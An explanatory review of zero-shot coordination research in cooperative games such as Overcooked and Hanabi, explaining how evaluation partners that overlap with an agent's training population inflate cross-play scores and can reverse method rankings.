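# Why testing agents with partners from their own training population overstates zero-shot coordination

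## How agents are trained and scored for cooperation with strangers

Zero-shot coordination (ZSC) is the ability of a trained agent to cooperate with a partner it has never met. The agents are mostly programs that learn cooperative games by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. The partner may be another program or a person. Researchers usually measure ZSC by cross-play, in which they train a number of agents, pair them with one another and average the scores. That average depends on which partners are included. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warned in *ZSC-Eval* that the partners used in testing can overlap with those used in training, which makes comparisons between methods unfair.

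### Why practice with oneself is not enough

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, posed the problem from the perspective of designers, such as firms that build self-driving cars separately. Their cars will meet in traffic situations that no firm foresaw, so the firms cannot settle in advance what each car will do. At most they can agree on a training method, and the problem is to find a good one. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) states the assumption more precisely, specifying that the players share a learning algorithm but have no shared labels for actions and observations. Other researchers use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely to mean cooperation with any new partner, especially people. What counts as a fair test depends on which meaning a researcher uses.

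The standard training method is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. It has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. Its flaw in cooperative games is that agents can learn conventions, which are arbitrary patterns of behaviour that work only if both partners follow them. Hu and colleagues showed this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice, and earn 1 point if the choices match. In self-play the agent controls both players, so it soon settles on the convention of choosing one lever, say the seventh, and earns the point every time. An agent from a separate training run may settle on the third lever and score just as well with itself, but the two agents earn nothing when paired.

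Hu and colleagues then reduced the reward for one lever to 0.9. Two strangers should now both choose that lever, since it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest. Guessing among the other nine would give them an average reward of about 0.11. Self-play never learns to choose the 0.9 lever, because an agent paired with a copy of itself can get a higher reward from any of the other nine. In the experiment, the self-play agents earned the full point during training and then failed to coordinate with each other.

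Self-play agents can also fail with new partners because they meet only the situations that their own habits lead to in training (Lupu, Hu and Foerster, 2021, *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*). A new partner is likely to lead them into unfamiliar ones. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates this cause with a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and whether the number is odd or even shows Bob which animal it was, whichever button Alice pressed. Bob therefore needs no convention, but Bobs trained by self-play still failed with unfamiliar Alices because each had grown used to the bulbs of particular buttons.

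### Two test games

Most experiments use Overcooked or Hanabi. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the research version of Overcooked, which is based on a popular video game. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, and serve the soup in a dish. Each soup earns the team a shared reward of 20, so a score of 200 means ten soups. An episode lasts 400 steps, and at each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

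The original benchmark has five kitchen layouts. Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents for each layout that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run. They then compared how well each agent performed with a copy of itself and with the other agents.

| Layout | What it demands | Average score with itself | Average score with the other nine |
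|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Not colliding in a tight space | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Taking the jobs that suit one's own side of the kitchen | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Getting round a loop without blocking the partner | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | A joint plan, since neither cook can serve a dish alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round | 163 | 59 |

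Agents score as well with a stranger as with a copy of themselves in the first two kitchens, but their score with a stranger falls by more than half in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Much of that loss came from unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues still trained each agent only with itself, but started the training episodes from states collected by pairing different agents. The score with other agents rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination. The researchers concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination itself, and they built a successor, OvercookedV2, in which the cooks lack some of the information they need.

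Carroll and colleagues had already found a similar drop when they paired self-play agents with a "human proxy", a program trained to imitate recordings of people playing together. The agents did far worse with the proxy than with copies of themselves. The proxy's poor play explains only part of this, since an agent that had trained directly with the proxy did much better with it.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, leans harder on conventions. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a benchmark. From a deck of 50 cards the team builds five stacks, one for each colour, running from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint picks out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand and costs one of eight tokens; a discard wins a token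 back. Three wrong plays end the game. Every card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25. (The published rules give zero to a team that loses all three lives, but much of the research counts the cards played up to that moment, and scores from different papers are not always on the same footing.)

Bard and colleagues calculate that a game of Hanabi allows at most 29 hints, too few to identify fully all the cards the team needs. Good players therefore use conventions to convey more than a hint's literal content. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with themselves but only 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner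 interpreted the same hint as "play your second card".

### Training with a population

The common remedy is to let the agent practise with many different partners. The agent being tested is called the ego agent, and its practice partners form its training population. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simple version, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which researchers still use as a baseline.

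FCP runs in two stages. In the first, the researchers train 32 agents in self-play, varying only the random seed. Because the runs are separate, the agents can arrive at different conventions. The researchers save a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, at three points in training: the start, when it reaches half of its final reward, and the end. The resulting 96 partners represent beginners, average players and experts, and saving them requires no extra training.

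In the second stage, the researchers freeze all 96 partners, so that they no longer learn, and train one new agent with partners drawn at random from the set. This ego agent learns an approximate best response to the whole population, which is a policy (a rule for turning observations into actions) that earns close to the highest possible return on average across all 96. Strouse and colleagues compared this method with population play, where a group of agents learn together in random pairings. In games with a shared reward, population play pushes the agents towards the same habits, and the result is not very different from self-play.

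The early checkpoints matter a great deal. When Strouse and colleagues repeated the training with only the final checkpoints, the ego agent delivered far fewer soups per episode, averaged over five kitchens. Its deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners, which act more or less at random. The full training population had included similar beginners, though not the same ones.

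FCP leaves the variety of its partners to chance, and later methods try to enforce it. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEP, which gives each partner a bonus for actions that the population as a whole seldom takes. MEP keeps FCP's two stages, but its ego agent trains more often with the partners it coordinates with least well. TrajeDi (Lupu and colleagues) adds a term to the training objective that grows as the partners' whole sequences of states and actions become more distinct. It trains the partners and their common best response, the ego agent, at the same time, so the partners also adapt to the ego agent.

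Another family of methods keeps changing the population during training. *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces COLE, which adds one strategy per generation. COLE scores every pair in the population, identifies the members that cooperate badly with the rest, and trains the new strategy mainly with them, along with some self-play. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces MAZE, which keeps separate populations of agents and partners for tasks in which the two sides have different abilities. In each generation, MAZE pairs agents with partners at random, updates both members of every pair, and then picks the next partners from an archive of varied past ones.

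Wang and colleagues write the aim of population methods as a single objective. The designer chooses a training population P and a procedure O that turns a population into an ego agent, so that the agent O(P) earns the highest average return with partners from Q, the set of unknown future partners. Because Q is not available for testing, researchers have to substitute another set of partners, called the evaluation pool.

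### The cross-play matrix

Researchers report results in a cross-play matrix, a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average return of agent *i* paired with agent *j*. Gessler and colleagues averaged over 500 episodes for each entry, and Hu and colleagues averaged over 10,000 games. Here is a small matrix with invented numbers on the Overcooked scale. Agents A1 and A2 come from two separate runs of algorithm A, and B1 comes from algorithm B.

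| | A1 | A2 | B1 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| **A2** | 110 | 190 | 60 | 120 |
| **B1** | 50 | 70 | 180 | 100 |

The diagonal entries (200, 190, 180) are each agent's score with itself, and the other entries are scores for pairs of different agents. The score for A1 with A2 differs slightly from the score for A2 with A1 because the row agent takes the first seat and the column agent takes the second, and the seats are not equivalent in an asymmetric kitchen.

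Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, defined separate scores for the different regions of such a table. Let J(x, y) be the expected return when agent x takes the first seat and agent y the second, and let E stand for the average over training runs. For an algorithm A, the scores are:

- Self-play score: SP(A) = E J(a, a), where a comes from a run of A.
- Same-algorithm cross-play: Same(A) = E J(a, a′), where a and a′ come from two independent runs of A.
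- Other-algorithm cross-play: Other(A) = E J(a, b), where a comes from A and b from a different algorithm in the experiment.

Papers often call the same-algorithm score intra-algorithm or inter-seed cross-play, and the other-algorithm score inter-algorithm cross-play. In the invented matrix, algorithm A has a self-play score of 195, a same-algorithm score of 115 and an other-algorithm score of 50. Some papers, including *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026), average over both seatings, which would raise A's other-algorithm score from 50 to 55.

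People tend to want the row average because it gives one number per agent, but it is also the easiest figure to misread because it depends on which partners are included. A1 and A2 tie at 120 across the full row, but without the diagonal A1 drops to 80 and A2 to 85, and with B1 as the only partner they score 40 and 60. Lucas and Allen warned that other-algorithm scores from different pools are not comparable, and that a pool can favour one class of algorithms by containing many of them.

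Same-algorithm cross-play, which Hu and colleagues adopted as a convenient proxy for coordination with people, remains the main measure. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had large language models write policies as program code and revise them after self-play trials. The programs beat FCP and the other earlier methods they were compared with in all six OvercookedV2 kitchens tested. In one kitchen, separately trained FCP agents averaged 1 point with each other, while programs written separately by GPT-6 Astra averaged 191. In both cases, the agents were paired with partners produced by the same method. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) likewise defines cross-play as pairing agents trained under the same paradigm with different seeds.

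Other experiments draw on a wider pool of partners. Strouse and colleagues scored FCP with a human proxy, untrained agents, and self-play agents from held-out seeds. Li and colleagues scored COLE with the best models of the competing methods and of COLE itself, which they called expert partners. All of these results are called zero-shot coordination, and any of the scores is hard to interpret without knowing which policies the agent was paired with.

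## Which evaluation partners count as unseen

Researchers agree that a test of ZSC needs unseen partners, but they disagree on which partners count as unseen. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's own copy as seen and an agent from any other random seed as unseen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports separate scores for partners from the same seed, from other seeds and from other ZSC methods, and calls only the last group "held-out". In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) are stricter still, using as held-out partners scripted programs that appear in no competitor's training population. A self-play agent from a new seed therefore counts as unseen for Wolski and colleagues, but not as held-out in the other two papers.

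### A definition by identity

The simplest definition depends only on which partners an agent trained with. Let *e* be the ego agent and T(*e*) its training population, meaning every policy that ever chose the partner's actions while *e* was learning. An evaluation partner *q* is seen if *q* = *e* or *q* belongs to T(*e*), and unseen otherwise. Here, a policy is one network with fixed weights. The same policy can be seen for one ego agent in an experiment and unseen for another.

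When a method's population changes during training, a partner counts as unseen only if the agents have never trained with it, even earlier in training. MAZE keeps an archive of 20 past partners and drops the oldest when the archive overflows, but the agents have already trained with the partners it drops. By default, Xue and colleagues deploy five MAZE agents together and let them vote on each action, so a partner that trained with any of the five is familiar to at least one voter.

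A copy of the ego agent counts as a seen partner because it shares all of the ego agent's habits, which no real stranger would. The ego agent can still score poorly with its copy if it never trained with one. A self-play agent trains with itself, but an FCP agent trains only with frozen partners and first meets its own copy in the evaluation. Gessler and colleagues suggest this as one reason FCP agents score below self-play agents in OvercookedV2 even when each plays with itself. Li and colleagues similarly found that a version of COLE trained without self-play scored much lower with its own copy than a version that spent a quarter of its training on self-play.

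### Degrees of familiarity

Most evaluation partners are neither the ego agent nor a member of its training population, but some are much more closely related to those agents than others. The table lists partners by origin, from most to least familiar.

| Evaluation partner | Example | Seen? |
|---|---|---|
| The ego agent itself | The diagonal of most cross-play matrices | Yes |
| A member of its training population | One of the 96 frozen partners of an FCP agent | Yes |
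| Another checkpoint of such a member | The same partner at three-quarters of its final reward, a point that FCP does not save | No, on a technicality |
| An agent from a fresh run of the same method | Two FCP agents, each with its own population | No |
| An agent from another method that builds partners in the same way | An FCP agent and a MEP agent, which both learn from partners that trained in self-play | No |
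| An agent that shares only the base learner or code | A MAZE agent and a plain self-play agent, built on the same public code | No |

Human partners would come below the last row of the table. They strictly qualify as unseen, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues noted in *Quantifying Zero-Shot Coordination Capability with Behavior Preferring Partners* (2023), the first version of the ZSC-Eval paper.

The checkpoint row shows that a partner can count as "unseen" under strict identity and still behave much like a training partner. Training each member of the population for a few more minutes would change its weights but hardly change its behavior. With COLE, the ego agent's earlier versions belong in the same category, since each generation starts from the previous one and the population consists largely of those versions.

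Evaluation partners can also resemble the training population when both are built in similar ways. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) produces varied training partners by rewarding them for particular events, such as picking up a dish. Wang and colleagues build their evaluation partners in much the same way, although they restrict the rewards to encourage sensible behaviour and use a different rule to select the final set. An HSP agent has therefore trained with similar partners, even though it has never met the ones used in the evaluation.

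Between partners from a new seed and partners from a new method, Wolski and colleagues add partners from a different implementation of the same method. Two teams that implement a method separately will make different small choices in their code, and changing the seed doesn't change those choices. They tested this with Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed to stop agents from choosing arbitrarily between symmetrical options such as identical levers. They wrote 22 variants of it for Yokai, a cooperative game used as an alternative to Hanabi, and trained eight seeds of each. Half of the variants played too badly with themselves to be useful. Among the other 11, agents from the same variant but different seeds averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85.

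Changing the code therefore made a partner no less familiar than changing the seed did. This supports the usual shortcut of varying only the seed, but the evidence comes from one game and one method, and a single team made all the variants by switching known settings. Other-Play is also designed to remove arbitrary conventions, so a method that leaves more to chance could be more sensitive to code changes.

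The table orders partners by origin, but partners with a more distant origin are not always harder to coordinate with. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained Hanabi agents with several standard self-play methods. Agents trained with one of these methods, VDN, scored lower with VDN agents from different seeds (7.70 points on average) than with agents trained by other methods (9.97).

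### Identity and similarity

Two different policies can behave alike. The simplest case is a newly initialised network, which plays about as randomly as the untrained partners in FCP's population.

The lever game from the previous section shows how common such repeats can be. Suppose each self-play run settles at random on one of ten equally good levers. If a training population contains 32 separate runs, the chance that a fresh run chooses a lever already in the population is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. With only five runs, the population size Xue and colleagues used for their FCP baseline, the chance is 41%. In both cases the fresh agent is unseen by identity, but the ego agent has often practised with its convention. Real games have many more conventions, and nobody knows how evenly training runs spread over them.

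Yu and colleagues devised a way to measure the resemblance. They let the ego agent *e* play with a test partner *q*. At every turn they also give the history of the game so far, τ, to the training partner *p*, and check whether it would have made the same move. The similarity is the share of turns on which the two agree:

S(*q*, *p*) = E[1 if *q*(τ) = *p*(τ), otherwise 0]

The average is over games between *e* and *q*, so it covers only the situations that arise in them. Two partners could differ completely in other situations without affecting the average.

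The researchers then trained ten agents with each of three self-play methods and played 10,000 games of Hanabi for each of the 900 possible pairings. Scores rose almost linearly with similarity, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.91 depending on the method. Thirty of the pairings match an agent with itself, which maximizes similarity and presumably raises the correlation, but they are a small part of the data. At least in Hanabi, a partner's similarity to the training partner predicts much of the score, even among partners the agent never trained with.

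Partners can be compared by more than their individual moves. Teiletche and colleagues give the example of two cooks who take different paths through the kitchen but follow the same strategy, such as only ever carrying onions. A measure based on movement would count them as diverse, but a partner who needs to know which jobs are left would barely notice the difference. Wang and colleagues prefer to compare partners by their best responses because, in their view, variety among partners matters when it calls for different behaviour from the ego agent.

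### Three borderline partners

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, dispensed with a separate population altogether. Their method, E3T, trains the ego agent with a partner that mixes the ego agent's own policy with random moves:

π(partner) = ε π(random) + (1 − ε) π(ego)

The researchers set ε to 0.5 in four of the five Overcooked kitchens. The partner then follows the ego agent's policy half the time and otherwise picks one of six actions at random. If the ego agent has one clear preference in a situation, its partner makes the same choice 58% of the time (a half, plus a sixth of the other half). In Forced Coordination they set ε to 0, which removes the random moves and makes the training partner almost a copy of the ego agent. The only difference is that E3T agents receive a prediction of what their partner will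 do next, and during training the copy gets a random prediction instead.

A copy of an E3T agent is thus a seen partner by definition, and it also closely resembles the agent's practice partner. Yan and colleagues prove that the best response to the mixture, when paired with the unmixed policy, loses at most 4αε/(1 − γ)² compared with self-play. α is the largest possible reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. At ε = 0 the loss is zero. At ε = 0.5 the bound guarantees very little, because with a common discount factor of 0.99 it allows a loss of 20,000α, although the total return cannot exceed 100α.

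When Yan and colleagues compare methods, the diagonal of their matrix pairs E3T agents trained from different seeds. It therefore shows same-algorithm cross-play, whereas the diagonal of most other matrices shows self-play, in which an agent is paired with a copy of itself. The E3T partners are unseen, but each of them, like the agent being tested, learned alongside a noisy version of itself.

MAZE's agent always plays the same one of two roles, so it needs a partner that can play the other. Xue and colleagues ran the method again with the roles exchanged and took a test partner from that run. They point out that the agent and the partner "do not know each other", which is true in that the two never trained together. However, the partner was trained with the same method as MAZE's agent, while every competitor was trained with a different one. MAZE scored higher with this partner than any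 competitor did.

The self-play partner in the same experiment is harder to classify as seen or unseen. Xue and colleagues filled the population of their FCP baseline with self-play agents from five seeds, numbered 1000 to 5000, and used the same five seeds for all algorithms. They say that the test partner was trained by self-play but do not give its seed. FCP may have trained with that exact policy if it came from one of those five runs. If it came from a new seed, the policy itself is unseen, but it was produced by the same process as FCP's training partners.

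Strouse and colleagues report that their self-play test partners were held-out seeds from a population that mixed four kinds of network, with or without memory and either narrow or wide. One variant of FCP, trained with 32 partners of the same mixture and their earlier checkpoints, delivered 11.1 soups per episode with the held-out agents. Ordinary FCP, whose training partners all had the same kind of network, delivered 11.2. Training with the same kinds of network as the test partners brought no advantage, which suggests that a new architecture does little to make a partner unfamiliar. When the early checkpoints were left out of training, however, the mixed population raised deliveries from 6.9 to 8.6.

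### How much a new seed changes

Wang and colleagues trained several MEP populations that differed in random seed, hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) and network architecture. For each policy, they counted high-level events per episode, including onions and dishes picked up, items put on the counter, soups delivered and steps spent standing still. They applied principal components analysis, which condenses many counts into the few combinations that vary most, and plotted the results for two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. The MEP populations had learned similar behaviour despite these differences. The evaluation partners that Wang and colleagues had selected for variety were the most diverse.

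This evidence is visual, and Wang and colleagues give no distance between the populations, so the plots cannot show how much closer a second MEP population is to the first than, say, an FCP population would be. They also do not connect closeness in the plot to an ego agent's score. The choice of kitchens matters too. In Asymmetric Advantages, even self-play agents lose nothing when their partner changes, so any differences between partner populations would be harmless there.

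Event counts also omit the order and location of events. Two cooks who walk round the counter in opposite directions can pick up the same number of onions, deliver the same number of soups and still get in each other's way. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* gives an example of a difference that such counts can miss. When a cook in Counter Circuit holds an onion, stands below the right-hand pot and faces left, some self-play agents prefer to move left, while others prefer to move up or use the pot. Training runs do produce different habits here, but a population of a dozen runs would probably already contain both.

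*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) makes a finer comparison by sorting agents' plays in a card game with hints and discards into categories across five training runs. The runs agreed closely on the common categories. All the large disagreements were in rare categories, each with at most 0.87% of plays. In this setting, a partner trained from a new seed has mostly familiar habits and a few unusual ones.

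In other environments, pairing agents from training runs with different seeds can sharply reduce performance. Yan and colleagues trained three self-play policies for a football exercise in which three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. The attackers scored in 79% of attempts with the teammates they had trained with, but in only 7% when the researchers combined players from the three runs. In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues observed self-play agents using a private signal, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, some of these agents stopped moving and others kept delivering the wrong recipe.

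These results are compatible because a new seed can produce new behaviour only where the game allows several good solutions and the training method leaves the choice between them to chance. MEP's bonus for seldom-used actions may lead two populations to contain much the same behaviours, even if individual self-play agents differ. This is a plausible reading of the plots, but nobody has tested it by scoring one ego agent with both populations.

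### The partners in published tests

Wang and colleagues sorted the evaluation partners used in Overcooked research into six types. The methods in the table are examples from their list.

| Partner type | Methods tested with it | Main weakness, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | FCP, MEP, HSP, COLE | Expensive, slow and impossible to repeat exactly |
| Human proxies | FCP, MEP, MAZE, HSP, COLE | Unlike real people, and not diverse |
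| Trained self-play agents | FCP, MAZE, LIPO | Similar to the training populations |
| Trained adaptable agents | MAZE, COLE | Unfair in cross-play |
| Rule-based specialists | HSP, LIPO | Need an expert to write them, and hard to extend |
| Random agents | FCP, MAZE | Lack high-level skill |

LIPO is a method that trains partners to be incompatible with one another. Self-play agents are considered poor test partners because of their similarity, even when the ego agent has never encountered them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) nevertheless uses 40 such partners, trained with four ordinary self-play methods. The paper's rationale is that same-algorithm cross-play alone is not a rigorous test, and that partners from methods not designed for zero-shot coordination at least come from outside the method being tested.

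Trained adaptable agents are not always unseen partners. They are the finished products of ZSC methods, and researchers pair them with one another to see which method cooperates best. Wang and colleagues list MAZE and COLE under this type in their table and add LIPO in their discussion. E3T also belongs here, since Yan and colleagues paired it with FCP, MEP and other E3T agents. Li and colleagues called their expert partners "unseen" even though they included COLE's own models. Wang and colleagues consider overlap with training partners inevitable in such comparisons. This overlap can even include the ego agent itself, and it can make a method's score misleadingly high.

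## Why familiar partners raise the score

Wang and colleagues make their case that overlap inflates scores in a short passage in the appendix to ZSC-Eval. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Zero-shot coordination means performance with unseen partners.
2. The pool in a cross-play test contains some seen partners.
3. Agents score higher with seen partners than with unseen ones.
4. The average over the pool therefore overstates zero-shot coordination.

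The conclusion follows from the premises, but the passage gives no measurements, and some of the premises hold only in some experiments.

ZSC is by definition coordination with unseen partners, which excludes an agent's own copies. Copies do meet in practice. Two cars from the same firm may arrive at the same junction, and Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that AI companies may tune a language model to work well with other instances of itself. A score that includes copies could help predict how well they would work together, but it would not measure ZSC.

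Whether a pool contains seen partners varies from paper to paper, so Wang and colleagues, whose examples include COLE and MAZE, go too far in calling the overlap inevitable. In the COLE paper, Li and colleagues describe each score as the mean for a model "playing with all others", so no model played with itself. The MAZE partner that Xue and colleagues used, as described earlier, came from a separate run. Averaging a whole row of a cross-play matrix for self-play agents always includes a seen partner, because the diagonal entry is an agent's score with itself. Lucas and Allen avoided this in their same-algorithm scores by excluding games in which an agent played itself.

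### A game that rewards private codes

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) devised a small signalling game that isolates the reason agents do better with partners they know, and Lucas and Allen later used it. The first player sees either a cat or a dog, and the second has to guess which. The players share one score.

| Player | Choice | Effect on the shared score |
|---|---|---|
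| First | Send the signal 0 or 1 | None |
| First | Reveal the animal | −5 |
| First | Leave | The game ends with 1 point |
| Second | Guess the animal | +10 if right, −10 if wrong |
| Second | Leave | The game ends with 0.5 points |

Unlike the numbered bulbs in the earlier guessing game, the signal here means nothing unless the players share a code.

Two agents that train together can develop a code, such as 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. They then earn 10 points in every game, twice what they would get by revealing the animal (10 − 5). Training for reward therefore favours a code, but, as with the levers, chance decides which one. If the two players use opposite codes, the guess is always wrong and they lose 10 points. An agent with an arbitrary code earns 10 with half of all strangers and −10 with the other half, for an average of 0. When Hu and colleagues paired the players from ten self-play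 runs, the cross-play matrix looked like a checkerboard, with 10 in about half of the cells and −10 in the rest.

The first player's best policy with a stranger is to reveal the animal. If the second player sees a signal and considers both codes equally likely, they should leave, because they can expect 0.5 points from leaving and 0 from guessing. The first player can therefore expect 0.5 points from signalling, compared with 1 from leaving and 5 from revealing. Hu and colleagues' method, off-belief learning (OBL), finds this policy by training agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if they were random, so the agents don't read any code into them. Their OBL agents earned 5 points both with themselves and with each other.

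Suppose we test an agent with a private code in a pool of its own training partner and three strangers. Its expected scores are 10, 0, 0 and 0, which average 2.5. (Any single pool will give −5, 0, 5 or 10, depending on how many of the strangers happen to share the code.) The agent has no ability to coordinate with strangers, but an average of 2.5 makes it look as if it has some. The average also puts it ahead of a first player who always leaves and collects 1 point, even though that player does better with strangers.

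Language models that have never trained together show the same pattern. Hayler and colleagues gave several models a written description of the game and told them to aim for high scores with independently developed partners. Gemini 3 Pro always used "light on" to mean a cat, so it coordinated well with its own copy. GPT-5.2's reasoning led it to the opposite code. In one failed game between them, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that either code would be arbitrary, but picked one to avoid losing the 5 points.

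A copy is a familiar partner here because it tends to reason in the same way, but that doesn't guarantee success. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so a copy couldn't learn the animal from the light. GPT-5.2 revealed the animal in about 75% of games at first. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so in only about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on for both cats and dogs. Newer models are not reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol reveals the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 does.

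### How much a familiar partner adds

The effect on a pool average is easy to calculate. Let the pool contain *n* partners, of which *m* are seen, and let f = m/n be the seen share. Let S be the agent's average return with the seen partners and U its average return with the unseen ones. Then:

score = (mS + (n − m)U) / n = fS + (1 − f)U

The quantity that the test is meant to measure is U. Subtracting it leaves the overstatement:

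score − U = f(S − U)

In the signalling game, f is 1/4, S is 10 and U is 0, which gives 2.5 again. The difference S − U is the seen-unseen gap. For self-play agents from a single method, Wolski and colleagues compute this gap by subtracting the off-diagonal mean of a cross-play matrix from its diagonal mean.

A Hanabi table in *Off-Belief Learning* provides an example. Hu and colleagues tested several methods with three fixed partners. They picked one partner, Rank Bot, at random from the same five Other-Play runs that supplied the Other-Play scores, so one of the five agents was presumably paired with itself. Other-Play agents averaged 24.14 points with themselves and 21.77 with each other. With f = 1/5, the formula predicts 22.24 points with Rank Bot. The reported score is 22.81, with a margin of 0.87.

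The agent's own copy therefore accounts for only about half a point of the advantage. Most of it comes from the other four pairings, which match agents from separate runs of the same method. Other-Play agents averaged 4.05 points with Color Bot, a variant trained to favour colour hints, and 8.55 with Clone Bot, which imitates human players. Including Rank Bot raises Other-Play's average over the fixed partners from 6.3 to 11.8. The researchers explain why the Rank Bot score is so high.

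A single familiar partner raises the average less in a larger pool. If the agent's own copy is the only seen partner, f is 1/n and the overstatement is (S − U)/n. A gap of 120 points adds 30 points to the average in a pool of four but only 6 in a pool of twenty. In Lucas and Allen's Hanabi pool of 128 agents, SAD agents averaged 23.9 points with themselves, 4.5 with other SAD agents and 7.3 with agents from other methods. Counting a SAD agent's game with itself would therefore have raised its average over the whole pool by about 0.15 points at most. A larger pool reduces the overstatement only if the extra partners are unseen, because adding more members of the agent's own training population would raise f.

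### When the better method comes second

An overstatement would do little harm to a comparison if it raised every method's score by the same amount. It can change the ranking when methods differ in their seen-unseen gap. Suppose method A averages 180 with seen partners and 60 with unseen ones, while method B averages 100 and 80. B is better with strangers, but its lead disappears as the seen share grows:

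| Seen share of the pool | Score of A | Score of B | Method ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | B |
| 1/10 | 72 | 82 | B |
| 1/5 | 84 | 84 | Tie |
| 1/4 | 90 | 85 | A |
| 1/2 | 120 | 90 | A |

With one seen partner in four, the test overstates A by 30 points and B by only 5, so A comes first. In general, the ranking reverses when A leads with seen partners, B leads with unseen ones, and the seen share exceeds

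f* = (U_B − U_A) / [(U_B − U_A) + (S_A − S_B)]

In this example, that share is 20 / (20 + 80), or one fifth. The closer two methods' scores are with strangers, the smaller the share of familiar partners needed to rank the worse method first.

The share of test partners seen in training can also differ between methods. Two methods might both average 180 with seen partners and 60 with unseen ones. If one of the four test partners came from the first method's training population and none came from the second's, the first would score 90 and the second 60, although both coordinate equally well with unseen partners.

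Data from Teiletche and colleagues suggest that including familiar partners could reverse the ranking of real agents. In Overcooked, CoMeDi, a method that seeks partners with incompatible conventions, averaged 313 with its training partners and 86 with the scripted held-out partners. PopPlay, the researchers' own method, averaged 212 and 121. CoMeDi would therefore overtake PopPlay in a test pool where just over a quarter of the partners came from training.

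This is a calculation from their averages over only five runs, which vary widely, and no one tested such a pool. CoMeDi's training partners are also "seen" only in a loose sense, because its final agent never practises with them. It plays with itself and learns to imitate recordings of those partners.

### When familiar partners make no difference

Testing with familiar partners doesn't overstate zero-shot coordination if agents score equally well with unfamiliar ones, which can happen when the game doesn't require players to adapt to each other. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared pairs of agents that had learned together with pairs whose members came from separate training runs. In a game of collecting apples, the two players' combined reward was 147.34 with the familiar partner and 146.89 with the unfamiliar one, presumably because neither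 player needed the other. In laser tag, where players score by hitting each other with a beam, the combined reward was 34% lower with the unfamiliar partner on one map and 72% lower on a larger one.

S can also equal U because separate training runs arrive at the same policy. Hu and colleagues prove that OBL has a unique solution for a given starting policy, and their first-level Hanabi agents averaged 20.92 points with themselves and 20.85 with each other. But this result depends on who the unfamiliar partners are, since the same agents averaged only 13.56 with Clone Bot. Including an agent's own copy in a pool of human-like players such as Clone Bot would therefore inflate its score.

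A small gap doesn't show that an agent is good, either. A first player that always leaves the signalling game has no gap, because it earns 1 point with every partner.

Teiletche and colleagues report five methods' scores with training partners and held-out partners in four games. All five methods did better with their training partners in Overcooked. In the other three games, scores were higher with training partners in seven of the 15 comparisons, higher with held-out partners in seven and tied in one. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

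The clearest advantage outside Overcooked was in a game where two players must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. FCP averaged 1.68 out of 2 with its training partners and 0.93 with strangers. Conventions matter in this game because each self-play agent tends to prefer one landmark. A set of four such agents covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks on average.

### When familiar partners lower the score

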